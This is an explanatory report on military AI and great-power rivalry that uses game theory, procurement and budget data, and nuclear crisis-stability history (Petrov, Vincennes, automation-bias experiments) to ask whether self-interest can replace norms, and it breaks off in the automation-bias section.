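# Military AI, Cyber and Biological Risks, and Great-Power Rivalry: Can Self-Interest Replace Norms?

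## What do "arms race", "norm" and "self-interest" mean in military AI?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces for any purpose, from ordering spare parts to picking out targets. The United States, China and Russia are all adopting it, and governments disagree about whether its use needs agreed rules or whether self-interest will keep each state careful enough.

The disagreement showed at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed a list of 20 principles, even though it was not legally binding. The United States and China declined. The number of signatories had risen to 40 by 26 February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, explained the reluctance to sign as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits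 but do not want to hold themselves back while adversaries go ahead, as reported in The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*.

Brekelmans took the phrase from game theory, where it has an exact meaning. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a government that follows its own interest never holds back, however much it trusts its rivals. If military AI fits that model, self-interest alone will not produce restraint. But a different game, which looks much like this one, has a different outcome.

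### What counts as military AI

Most military AI in American service is software that helps people with staff work. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* describes narrow applications that help humans process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), US forces in the war on Iran used AI tools to pull intelligence together, help rank targets and build strike packages, which are plans that match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. These tools are decision-support systems, which analyse data or recommend an action and leave the decision to a human. Over the next few years, according to the same article, armed forces will probably adopt AI agents, systems that take actions themselves, for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

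Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action. A drone that a pilot steers by video link does not qualify, even if software keeps it level.

The two differ because one leaves the decision to a person, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken that difference in practice. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, explains the problem in an interview, Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). If users treat an algorithm that is right 80% of the time as if it were right 95% of the time, they rely on it more than its record justifies, much as some airline pilots have trusted an autopilot despite other signs of trouble. A human still approves each strike, but with less independent judgement.

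The breadth of the category also makes it awkward to regulate. An agreement "on military AI" might cover both a program that schedules engine repairs and a missile that chooses its own target. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, therefore advise negotiators to decide which uses they want to govern and then write a definition that fits them.

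### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a rapid, competitive military build-up in which each rival responds to the other. Two neighbours that both modernise their forces are not in an arms race if they do so gradually or for reasons unrelated to each other.

Politicians use the word more freely. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said "[m]ilitary AI is going to be a race" when he ordered the integration of AI into a range of systems. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denied that any AI arms race existed, but warned that belief in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and put unsafe systems into service.

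States can also slide into a competition that none of them wants. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size threatened any country with a coast, colonies or sea trade. Germany then built its own fleet, which Britain saw as a weapon aimed at Britain, and both countries had reason to be afraid.

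Military AI can likewise both protect a state and threaten its rival. Software that combines drone video with satellite images can warn of an attack, and it can also find a rival's mobile missile launchers. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cautions that such tracking could undermine a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. He also doubts that the tracking would work well enough, but the rival has to plan without knowing whether it would.

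### Two games

Game theory reduces such a situation to choices and payoffs. Suppose two states, A and B, each have a new AI system that would help in war but that nobody has fully tested. Each state can field its system now or hold it back. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order and rough spacing matter. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B fields |
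|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fields** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by fielding and 3 by showing restraint too. If B fields, A gets 1 by fielding and 0 by showing restraint. A therefore gains one point by fielding, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both field and each gets 1, when each would have had 3 if both had shown restraint. A promise of restraint from B doesn't change this, because A would do best to field even if it fully believed the promise.

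Jervis found this reasoning almost word for word in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Britain would gain if it built a line and Russia did not, and would be much worse off if only Russia built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have spent a good deal of money. The memorandum concluded in favour of building. It never mentioned the option of neither side building, which is worth 3 to each in the table.

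The payoffs could instead be 4 for mutual restraint and only 3 for fielding alone, perhaps because the risk of accidents with an untested system cancels part of the advantage.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A fields** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the assurance game, which Jervis calls the Stag Hunt after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag together or chase rabbits separately. A does best by matching B, restraining if B restrains (4 against 3) and fielding if B fields (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual fielding are both stable once reached, and which one the states reach depends on whether they trust each other.

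Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. Restraining then earns A an average of 4*p*, and fielding earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, so A must trust B enough to put *p* above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint earns 3*p* and fielding earns 1 + 3*p*, so fielding is always one point better, whatever the value of *p*.

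The worse it is for A to be without the system while B has it, the surer A must be that B will hold back. If A's payoff in that case is −2 instead of 0, A must be more than 75% sure for restraint to be the better choice. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, because two states that both prefer mutual restraint can still end up fielding the system if neither is sure enough that the other will hold back.

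Restraint is easier to sustain when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, because each rival can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose both hold back until one fields the system, after which both field it for good. The state that fields first gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses two in every later round (1 instead of 3). Restraint then holds as long as each state values a round at least a third as much as the one before it. This assumes that the other side notices a breach at once. If the breach stays hidden for one extra round, the state that cheats gains the extra point twice, and the minimum weight it must place on the next round rises from 0.33 to about 0.58.

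*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) links the success of reciprocity to the ability to tell cooperation from defection. That is harder with military AI than with railways, which are hard to hide. Sweijs and Romansky point out that an AI-enabled system may look exactly like one without AI, can switch between modes, and can receive new software after inspectors leave.

Probably no single game fits all military AI, since the incentives depend on the use. Automated nuclear launch looks like an assurance game for most states, because it is hard to see how the benefits of having it first would outweigh the danger of an accidental war. Targeting software in a war already under way looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, since the side that has it can strike faster whatever the enemy does. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both models are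 usually inadequate for the problem to which people apply them. Real governments do choose among many degrees of testing and human control, while the models allow only two moves. Both models also leave out payoffs for civilians, which adding more moves would not fix.

### Rules, norms and restraint without an agreement

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct. The definition scholars cite most often is a "standard of appropriate behavior", from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, as quoted in E-International Relations' *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics*. Some norms are legally binding, such as the provisions of a treaty a state has joined. Others have no legal force, such as the A Coruña principles and the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed by Horowitz's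 count. A state that ignores these non-binding norms breaks no law, though it may damage its reputation.

States can show restraint without a shared text. Under reciprocal restraint, each side holds back as long as the other does, as in the repeated game, because it would otherwise risk losing the other's restraint. Unilateral restraint is a limit that a state sets on itself without requiring anything in return. For example, the United States undertook in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. The next government can drop such a limit, however. Neither kind of restraint is a norm at first, but either may become one if others come to expect it.

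A state's endorsement of a norm is poor evidence that it will follow it. Sweijs and Romansky describe "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm for its reputation, or to take part in the discussion, without changing its behaviour. They expect norms to take hold where key states find them acceptable, others can check compliance, and breaches have consequences. Horowitz has long doubted that compliance can be checked for military AI in nuclear systems, because few governments will let a rival examine the software.

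International humanitarian law, the binding law that governs conduct in war, applies to attacks that use AI as it does to any others. Global Challenges Foundation (2025) names its three main principles. Distinction requires armed forces to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution obliges commanders to take feasible steps to check targets and spare civilians. The foundation adds that states have not agreed on universal rules for using AI in war. According to Sweijs and Romansky, some specialists think the existing law is enough and see talk of new norms as a distraction, while others reply that somebody still has to spell out how the law applies to the new systems. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, observe that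 the summit texts typically ask armed forces to comply with humanitarian law when they use AI, which largely repeats an existing obligation.

In this debate, "without norms" therefore means without norms made for AI. Nobody is proposing that armed forces operate without the law of war.

### What self-interest is supposed to deliver

Self-interest here means a state's or armed force's own gains and losses, including retaliation and damage to its reputation, apart from any sense of obligation. States often support norms because it suits them, and Finnemore and Sikkink urge scholars to study how norms and rationality are connected instead of treating them as opposites. But if every norm that suits a state counts as self-interest, the claim that self-interest can replace norms becomes true by definition. The claim worth testing is that states would behave responsibly out of self-interest alone,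 without any shared expectations about military AI.

Put that way, it contains three claims. They are not equally plausible.

The most plausible claim is that self-interest yields reliable systems. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," Horowitz writes, and a system with large safety flaws by definition does not work well. In the interview he goes further, saying that systems that fail their tests will not be fielded. But this assumes that armed forces take the time to find the flaws, even when they also want the system quickly. A separate article in Lawfare argues that war rewards even marginal advantages, and that uncertainty about what AI can do adds to the pressure to integrate it quickly. Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" between humans and AI.

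Self-interest might also lead states to keep humans in control. Horowitz argues that leaders like to have the final say because they want a way out of a crisis, which they lose if they hand the decision to a machine. He names two exceptions. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces in a sudden attack may delegate in advance so that it can still retaliate. An autocrat who distrusts his officers may welcome a machine that lets him do without some of them. In that second case, the leader gains control while fewer people are able to object, so it matters whose control "human control" refers to.

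Protection of civilians and of rivals is the weakest of the three. Much of the harm is an externality, meaning it falls on people other than those who choose to act. A targeting system can be reliable and fully under its commander's control and still kill many civilians, if the commander has set it to allow that. Retaliation and lost reputation make the attacker bear some of the harm. How much depends on whether the victims have the means to retaliate or allies who care, and in many wars they have neither. Horowitz's argument concerns nuclear stability and was not meant to cover this kind of protection. He also recommends dialogue, norm-building and an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems.

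Responsible use must also be lawful. A binding rule on this already exists, so the question is whether self-interest is enough to make armed forces obey it.

A useful test of these claims is whether restraint holds when it puts an armed force at a disadvantage. A force gives up nothing by declining to field a system that does not work, and its decision does not reveal whether it acted from principle, law or convenience. The record is more informative when the system works, the enemy is gaining, and holding back means losing time, targets or soldiers. The same test applies to agreed norms. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that they will keep AI out of key decisions on using nuclear weapons, but leaders want to control those decisions anyway, so the promise has so far required little sacrifice. It would require more in a war in which one of these countries believed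 that its missiles were about to be destroyed on the ground.

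## How far have the major powers adopted military AI, and is it an arms race?

How much an armed force loses by limiting its use of AI depends on how far it already relies on AI and on what its rivals are doing. The United States publishes its strategy and budget, and China's army publishes many of its tenders and contracts, so outsiders can follow much of what both want to buy. They can learn little from orders and payments, however, about how well the systems work.

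### The United States

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, set out the current strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wants the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, to become an "AI-first" force, and he wrote that moving too slowly is now a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He ordered the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and project leaders to report every month on how fast they are deploying their systems. A "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not set by statute.

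Hegseth also ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with six months to produce a first demonstration. In Swarm Forge, elite combat units work with technology companies on new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Its partners include Pacific Command and Southern Command, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. GenAI.mil gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

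On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would build up drones and robotic systems across all the services. The Pentagon has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and last added one in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The new command would have "service-like authorities" (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026), which presumably means that it could develop and buy equipment much as the Army or the Navy does. The Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027 and needs the approval of Congress (Weeks, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026).

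The money is uncertain too. The Department of War requests $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), including $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them and $46 billion for data centres and other AI computing infrastructure. But the request is part of a separate $350 billion package that the administration wants Congress to pass through reconciliation, a fast-track procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). Even that may not be possible, since Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on defence spending, told a hearing in June that another reconciliation bill was "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*).

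### China

The best public evidence on China comes from contract notices issued by its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 PLA notices of AI-related contract awards from between January 2023 and December 2024. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identifies 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract and concentrates on 338 of them, which Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* describes as repeat winners. More than three quarters of the suppliers therefore won only once in two years.

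The PLA is evidently buying AI from many suppliers, not only from a few large state-owned companies. This fits the government's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which Beijing encourages the PLA and state-owned arms makers to work more closely with civilian companies and universities.

A contract award is better evidence than a speech, because a supplier has promised to deliver something. But a count of awards gives a contract for translation software the same weight as one for a drone swarm. The count includes only awards the PLA chose to publish, so it probably misses the most sensitive work. An award also doesn't show whether the product worked or reached a unit in the field.

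*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines an earlier stage of procurement, when the PLA tells suppliers what it wants. It covers thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years, all related to command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and finds that the PLA is seeking AI in every domain of warfare. According to CSET, some requests concern decision-support systems that would use open sources to inform strategic decisions, and others concern tactical decisions such as targeting. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the same researchers describe PLA tests of AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking and cyber defence.

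"Wish list" is a fair title, because an army that requests a system does not have it yet and may never get it. Chinese specialists have written frankly in their own journals about the difficulties of developing and deploying military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* catalogues the problems described in 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. Some of those problems may have eased since then. The two procurement studies are more recent, but they stop at the end of 2024, more than a year before the American strategy appeared.

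On paper, the United States and China both want software that merges data from many sensors, speeds up decisions and helps to pick targets. The clearest difference is that American forces have used such tools in a major war, while the Chinese documents record purchases and plans.

### Russia

Russia mass-produces drones for its war in Ukraine, but Ferguson (2026) argues in his opinion essay *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that it is in the worst position of all the major powers. He writes that Russia "lags badly" at every level of AI, from semiconductors and data centres to advanced models. He thinks this is largely because roughly one million people, including many of the country's best engineers, left within months of the 2022 invasion.

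This is one commentator's verdict, and his main purpose is to persuade Western governments to build drones faster. He gives no count of Russian systems or contracts to compare with CSET's figures for China. Another reason for caution is his own claim that cheaper chips are making it possible to put capable AI into every drone. If he is right, a country can fall far behind in advanced models and still field large numbers of weapons that find their own targets.

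### Is spending growing abnormally?

Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" in his memorandum. The defence analyst Paul Scharre rejected it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), using a testable definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. In 1979, Wallace described an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations at the same time, driven by military competition between them rather than by domestic pressures. The rivals must also be roughly comparable in strength and shape their policies with each other in mind. Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met these last two conditions.

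Scharre considered the major powers' spending on military AI far too small to be called an arms race, even allowing for the difficulty of counting software. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI-related research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, or roughly 0.7% of the total.

Leaving out drones, the AI items in the Department of War request now add up to $48.9 billion, about 3.4% of a total of $1.45 trillion. With drones included, the share is about 7%. These shares are only roughly comparable with the 2020 figure, which covered only research and development, while most of the new money would pay for computing infrastructure. But if Congress approved anything close to the request, American spending on military AI would not be trivial.

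Wallace's thresholds apply to total military spending, so that does not yet make it an arms race in his sense. The administration's total request for national defence is $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the year before, according to the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*. That implies about $1.06 trillion the year before. Without the $350 billion package, the regular budget is about $1.15 trillion.

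| Yearly military spending | Growth |
|---|---|
| Historical average in Wallace's account | 4–5% |
| Arms race in Wallace's account | over 10%, sometimes 20–25% |
| US request for 2027 with the extra package | 42% |
| US request for 2027 without it | about 9% |

So the United States either exceeds Wallace's threshold or falls just short of it, depending on what Congress does with one package. Both American figures would be slightly lower if adjusted for inflation, as Wallace's were. A single year is also a short period for judging whether there is an arms race.

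The budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office under Special Operations Command, rose about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to DroneXL (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. But officials at the budget briefing said that total drone and counter-drone spending would triple. That is still a remarkable increase, but most of the 240-fold jump seems to come from routing the money through an office that had handled very little.

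The committees that write the annual spending bills have offered much less. The House committee gave the group $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee provides an extra $3 billion. Congress could still provide the rest through reconciliation.

In a classic arms race, as Scharre describes it, rivals spend an ever greater share of their nations' wealth for little or no gain on each other. By that measure, the United States is well below its Cold War average, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The statement describes the bill as the largest annual investment of its kind in American history, after inflation, but notes that it amounts to 3.22% of GDP.

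Armed forces can also fund AI by cutting other weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if the package failed, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect funding for its drones, according to Smith. The department has already proposed reducing or ending funding for Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters and for an early-warning aircraft, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports. An armed force that replaces helicopters with drones can modernise without increasing its total spending.

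All these figures describe one country, but Wallace's definition of an arms race requires at least two. CSET's studies cannot show how fast Chinese spending is growing, because a count of contracts over two years is compatible with both 5% and 25% annual growth.

### Are they reacting to each other, and is the motive military?

China and the United States both measure themselves against rivals. Chinese defence scholars see AI as a chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it, according to CSET. In his memorandum for the Department of War, Hegseth wants to build on America's lead over its "adversaries" and release software updates faster than "the enemy" can adapt.

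In an arms race, though, one side's steps prompt the other's. When Germany launched battleships before 1914, Britain could count them and order more. That sequence is hard to find for AI. The public text of Hegseth's memorandum names neither China nor Russia, although its classified annex may. The Chinese contracts of 2023 and 2024 cannot be a response to an American strategy of 2026. China may have been responding to earlier American programmes, but a list of purchases does not show why they were made.

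American legislators are more explicit about the rivals. The Senate Appropriations Committee cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify its entire defence bill, including drones and missile defence. This is evidence of a reaction to rivals in general, but it does not link any particular AI system to a particular Chinese one. Some of the spending also has little to do with rivals. After the Pentagon proposed cutting the Chinook, the senators added $360 million to buy more of the helicopters, which looks more like a dispute at home than a move in a race against China.

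The motives are also mixed, because commercial innovation drives adoption alongside rivalry. Hegseth writes that the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. He intends to take advantage of the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are investing for their own reasons, and his 30-day rule ties the armed forces to the companies' release schedule. China's policy of military-civil fusion likewise has the PLA draw on civilian suppliers. Much of the technology would therefore advance in both countries even if their armed forces had no rival.

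If rivalry between armed forces set the pace of AI development, an agreement between them could slow it. But if companies set the pace, the underlying models would keep improving even if militaries held back, and each side would know that the other could adopt them later at short notice. That is also why Scharre saw AI as more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon.

This evidence does not yet justify calling the contest an arms race. The United States is attempting a build-up on that scale, but it may not get the money. The label would also require signs that Chinese spending is surging and that each country's programme is driving the other's, and neither the American documents nor CSET's studies contain them. Scharre thought "security dilemma" a much more accurate description, and it fits the facts better because it does not depend on how fast spending grows. A security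 dilemma is not necessarily safer, though, because the mechanisms that worry critics of an arms race can operate even without an arms race.

### Guessing at hidden software

A satellite can photograph a row of drones but not the software that coordinates them. Suppose a planner sees that a rival has 10,000 drones. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the software can coordinate only 100 at a time, a 30% chance that it can coordinate 1,000 and a 10% chance that it can coordinate all of them. The average, weighted by those chances, is 1,360 drones. But if an underestimate could lose a war, she will want defences against 10,000, more than seven times as many. Her rival sees those defences go up, cannot tell how good their software is, and makes the same kind of calculation, so both may end up preparing for a threat that neither has built.

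The conditions for an arms race are certainly present. The Department of War wants $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" but gives no public details, so Chinese analysts have to guess what the money would buy. Ferguson adds that states can hide or falsify software and training data so easily that reliable verification is nearly impossible.

Chemical weapons offer a precedent. Scharre recounts that Germany's interest in poison gas during the First World War grew partly out of fear of what France was developing. Both sides ended up with a weapon that added to their soldiers' suffering without giving either much of an advantage. More recently, Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how his country would respond if rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster than humans, even if the machines decided badly. He raised this concern before anyone had observed a rival doing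 so.

However, a worried question does not show that worry led to a programme. Showing that would require an official estimate that exaggerated a rival's software, and a later purchase that relied on it. Governments rarely release such estimates until decades later, so the case for this mechanism rests on reasoning and analogy. China's published tenders also work against the mechanism to some extent, because they let American analysts see what the PLA wants, though not how well any of it performs.

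### Pressure to shorten testing

The documents provide more direct evidence for this mechanism. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the Department of War must eliminate because, he says, military AI is a race in which "speed wins". In a speech on the strategy, he said the department now treats barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing as operational risks, and that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

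The new command continues in the same direction. Military Times reports that under Project Agincourt, which prepares for the command, the armed forces will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, "when possible", in combat. Combat reveals faults that no laboratory would find, but those faults can kill the operator's own side or nearby civilians before anyone has recorded them.

Here, at least, the decision-maker himself names the race as his reason, though it is harder to say whether it is the real one. Armed forces also cut tests for other reasons, and Scharre's best example involves no rival. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous pattern of airflow around the rotors. That airflow pattern later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service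 members. The programme's manager blamed the need to meet a funding deadline. A project with monthly progress reports and a six-month deadline could go wrong in the same way even without competition from China.

The orders also have limits, since the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive tests that the law requires. The Department of War still promises "rigorous, realistic testing" of every component of the Golden Dome, its planned missile shield. Hegseth could also argue that quick updates improve safety because they get repairs to the troops in days. This is true of faults that appear early and do little damage, but it is less reassuring for faults that appear only under attack.

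The 2026 documents show an intention to go faster, but they do not identify a system that failed in a way that a skipped test would have revealed. Such a failure would settle the matter. The documents also contain no information about how the PLA tests its systems.

### The race as an argument against rules

The race also serves as an argument for removing limits on military use of AI. In his memorandum for the Department of War, Hegseth dismisses "utopian idealism" about responsible AI. He wants models without usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications, and he gives his staff 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The law of war still applies under such a contract, but the supplier can no longer set stricter limits.

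Opponents of rules for military AI usually argue that rivals will not hold back, that rules slow down whoever follows them, and that coming second is worse than having an occasional accident. They conclude that rules must wait until the race is won.

Each step is open to challenge. Negotiations are partly meant to settle whether rivals will hold back, and security experts in both China and the United States have called for guardrails on military AI, according to The Korea Times. Some rules slow an armed force down, but so do systems that fail in the field and have to come back for repairs. Coming second is the worst outcome in both of the games described earlier. In the assurance game, however, each state does best if both hold back, so the fear of coming second is at least as strong a reason to seek a credible agreement as to go ahead.

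Ferguson argues that a treaty on AI weapons would need everyone to comply, and that because nobody can check compliance, such proposals are unwise as well as unlikely to succeed. This is a serious objection to treaties but a much weaker one to domestic rules. An American rule requiring targeting systems to pass certain tests works whether or not China has one, and American inspectors can enforce it. Ferguson himself believes in the arms race and still complains of "dangerously weak AI safety regulation".

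The memorandum gives some reason to doubt that the race caused the Pentagon to drop these limits. Hegseth justifies the new contract terms mainly by his opposition to "social ideology" in AI models and his wish to keep all lawful uses open. He mentions no Chinese system that made the terms necessary. He might well have removed the limits anyway and found the race a convenient argument. A rule that officials supported until a rival's progress changed their minds would be better evidence of cause.

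### Smaller wars as proving grounds

Armed forces learn from other people's wars. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) cites this figure in its study of wars in which great powers do not fight each other directly. Most research on AI and war assumes that such conflicts add much less to catastrophic risk than a war between great powers would, but Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang doubt that the gap is so large.

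One of their reasons is that smaller wars are a testing ground for military AI. When a new system works in battle, other states copy it or look for ways to counter it, which speeds up the competition. They point out that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging military knowledge.

To see how this could raise the risk of a great-power war, they multiply three quantities:

added risk = destabilising effect of smaller wars × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

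If smaller wars make relations between the great powers a fifth more unstable and nothing else changes, the risk also rises by a fifth, say from 1% to 1.2%. These numbers are only illustrative, as Kempkey and colleagues put no figures into the formula and judge each part in words. They consider it "likely" that smaller wars speed up competition in military AI, but they warn that this expresses confidence in the direction of a change and doesn't estimate its size. They add that whether faster competition makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new technologies favour attack or defence.

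The first link in this chain, from a smaller war to a major power's programme, is better supported than the other mechanisms because officials point to the war and ask for money to apply its lessons. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times. Military Times reports that when Hegseth announced the new command, he cited Ukraine as a lesson in how quickly armed forces must adapt their systems. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the armed forces have been slow to absorb the lessons of modern battlefields.

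Even so, the lesson from Ukraine is only partly about AI. The Pentagon was impressed in large part by how large numbers of cheap drones can destroy expensive equipment, which would be true even if a human pilot steered every drone. The United States is also reacting to events on a battlefield, and this becomes part of its rivalry with China only if Beijing sees the American build-up as a threat and responds to it.

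Another case in the paper shows how easy it is to get the later links wrong. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. People with cartel connections have also reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly drones. Kempkey and colleagues note that the growth in attacks came before those reports, which is a reason not to attribute it to that training. They also find that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread so far.

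If battlefield experience is as valuable as the major powers believe, they have a stake in other countries' wars. Hegseth counts two decades of combat data among America's greatest advantages and claims no other armed force can replicate it. China has not fought a war since 1979, which Ferguson regards as a severe handicap for training military AI. He suspects China already gets some data from Russia and Iran, but considers it far inferior to what Ukraine and the United States have.

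## Could military AI turn a crisis between nuclear powers into an unintended war?

A security dilemma is most dangerous in a crisis, when each government may have only minutes to judge whether the other is about to attack. Strategic stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War can still happen under strategic stability, but only if a government deliberately chooses it.

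Horowitz describes four ways AI could weaken this stability. Early-warning systems could raise false alarms, better surveillance could expose missile launchers and submarines, faster conventional fighting could leave leaders too little time to think, and states could put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. He also gives reasons to doubt each one.

### False alarms and the human check

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed American nuclear missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a computer error and correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack.

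Petrov's job was to report, and others would have decided whether to retaliate. Because he doubted the machine, he kept a false report from people who would have had very little time to check it. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. Nobody can know that, since his superiors might also have doubted it.

Oko did not use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. A modern system might, but its designers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large collection of real ones, and it could fail when reality differed from the simulations. An enemy or a third party might also hack it or feed it false signals. A government that trusted the system completely might even remove the watch officers, leaving no one to question a false alarm as Petrov did.

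AI could also make warnings more accurate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the optimists' case that better software would reduce false alarms and miss fewer real attacks, which matters because a first strike is more likely to succeed if nobody sees it coming. Horowitz adds that software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think before responding.

However, better software helps less if people stop checking it. Suppose an old system raises one false alarm every ten years, and the officer on duty catches nine out of ten. One false alarm per century gets past him. A new system raises only one false alarm per century, but the officer has come to trust it so much that he accepts whatever it shows, so one per century still gets past him. With these invented numbers, automation bias cancels out a tenfold improvement in the software.

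A human check does not always help either. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. They call this opposite error algorithm aversion. In 2003, by contrast, failures in the tracking and identification software of American Patriot missiles helped cause two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people.

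### Do people trust machines too much?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from its wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

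People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm, while those who knew a little trusted it too much. This overconfidence levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer more prone to automation bias.

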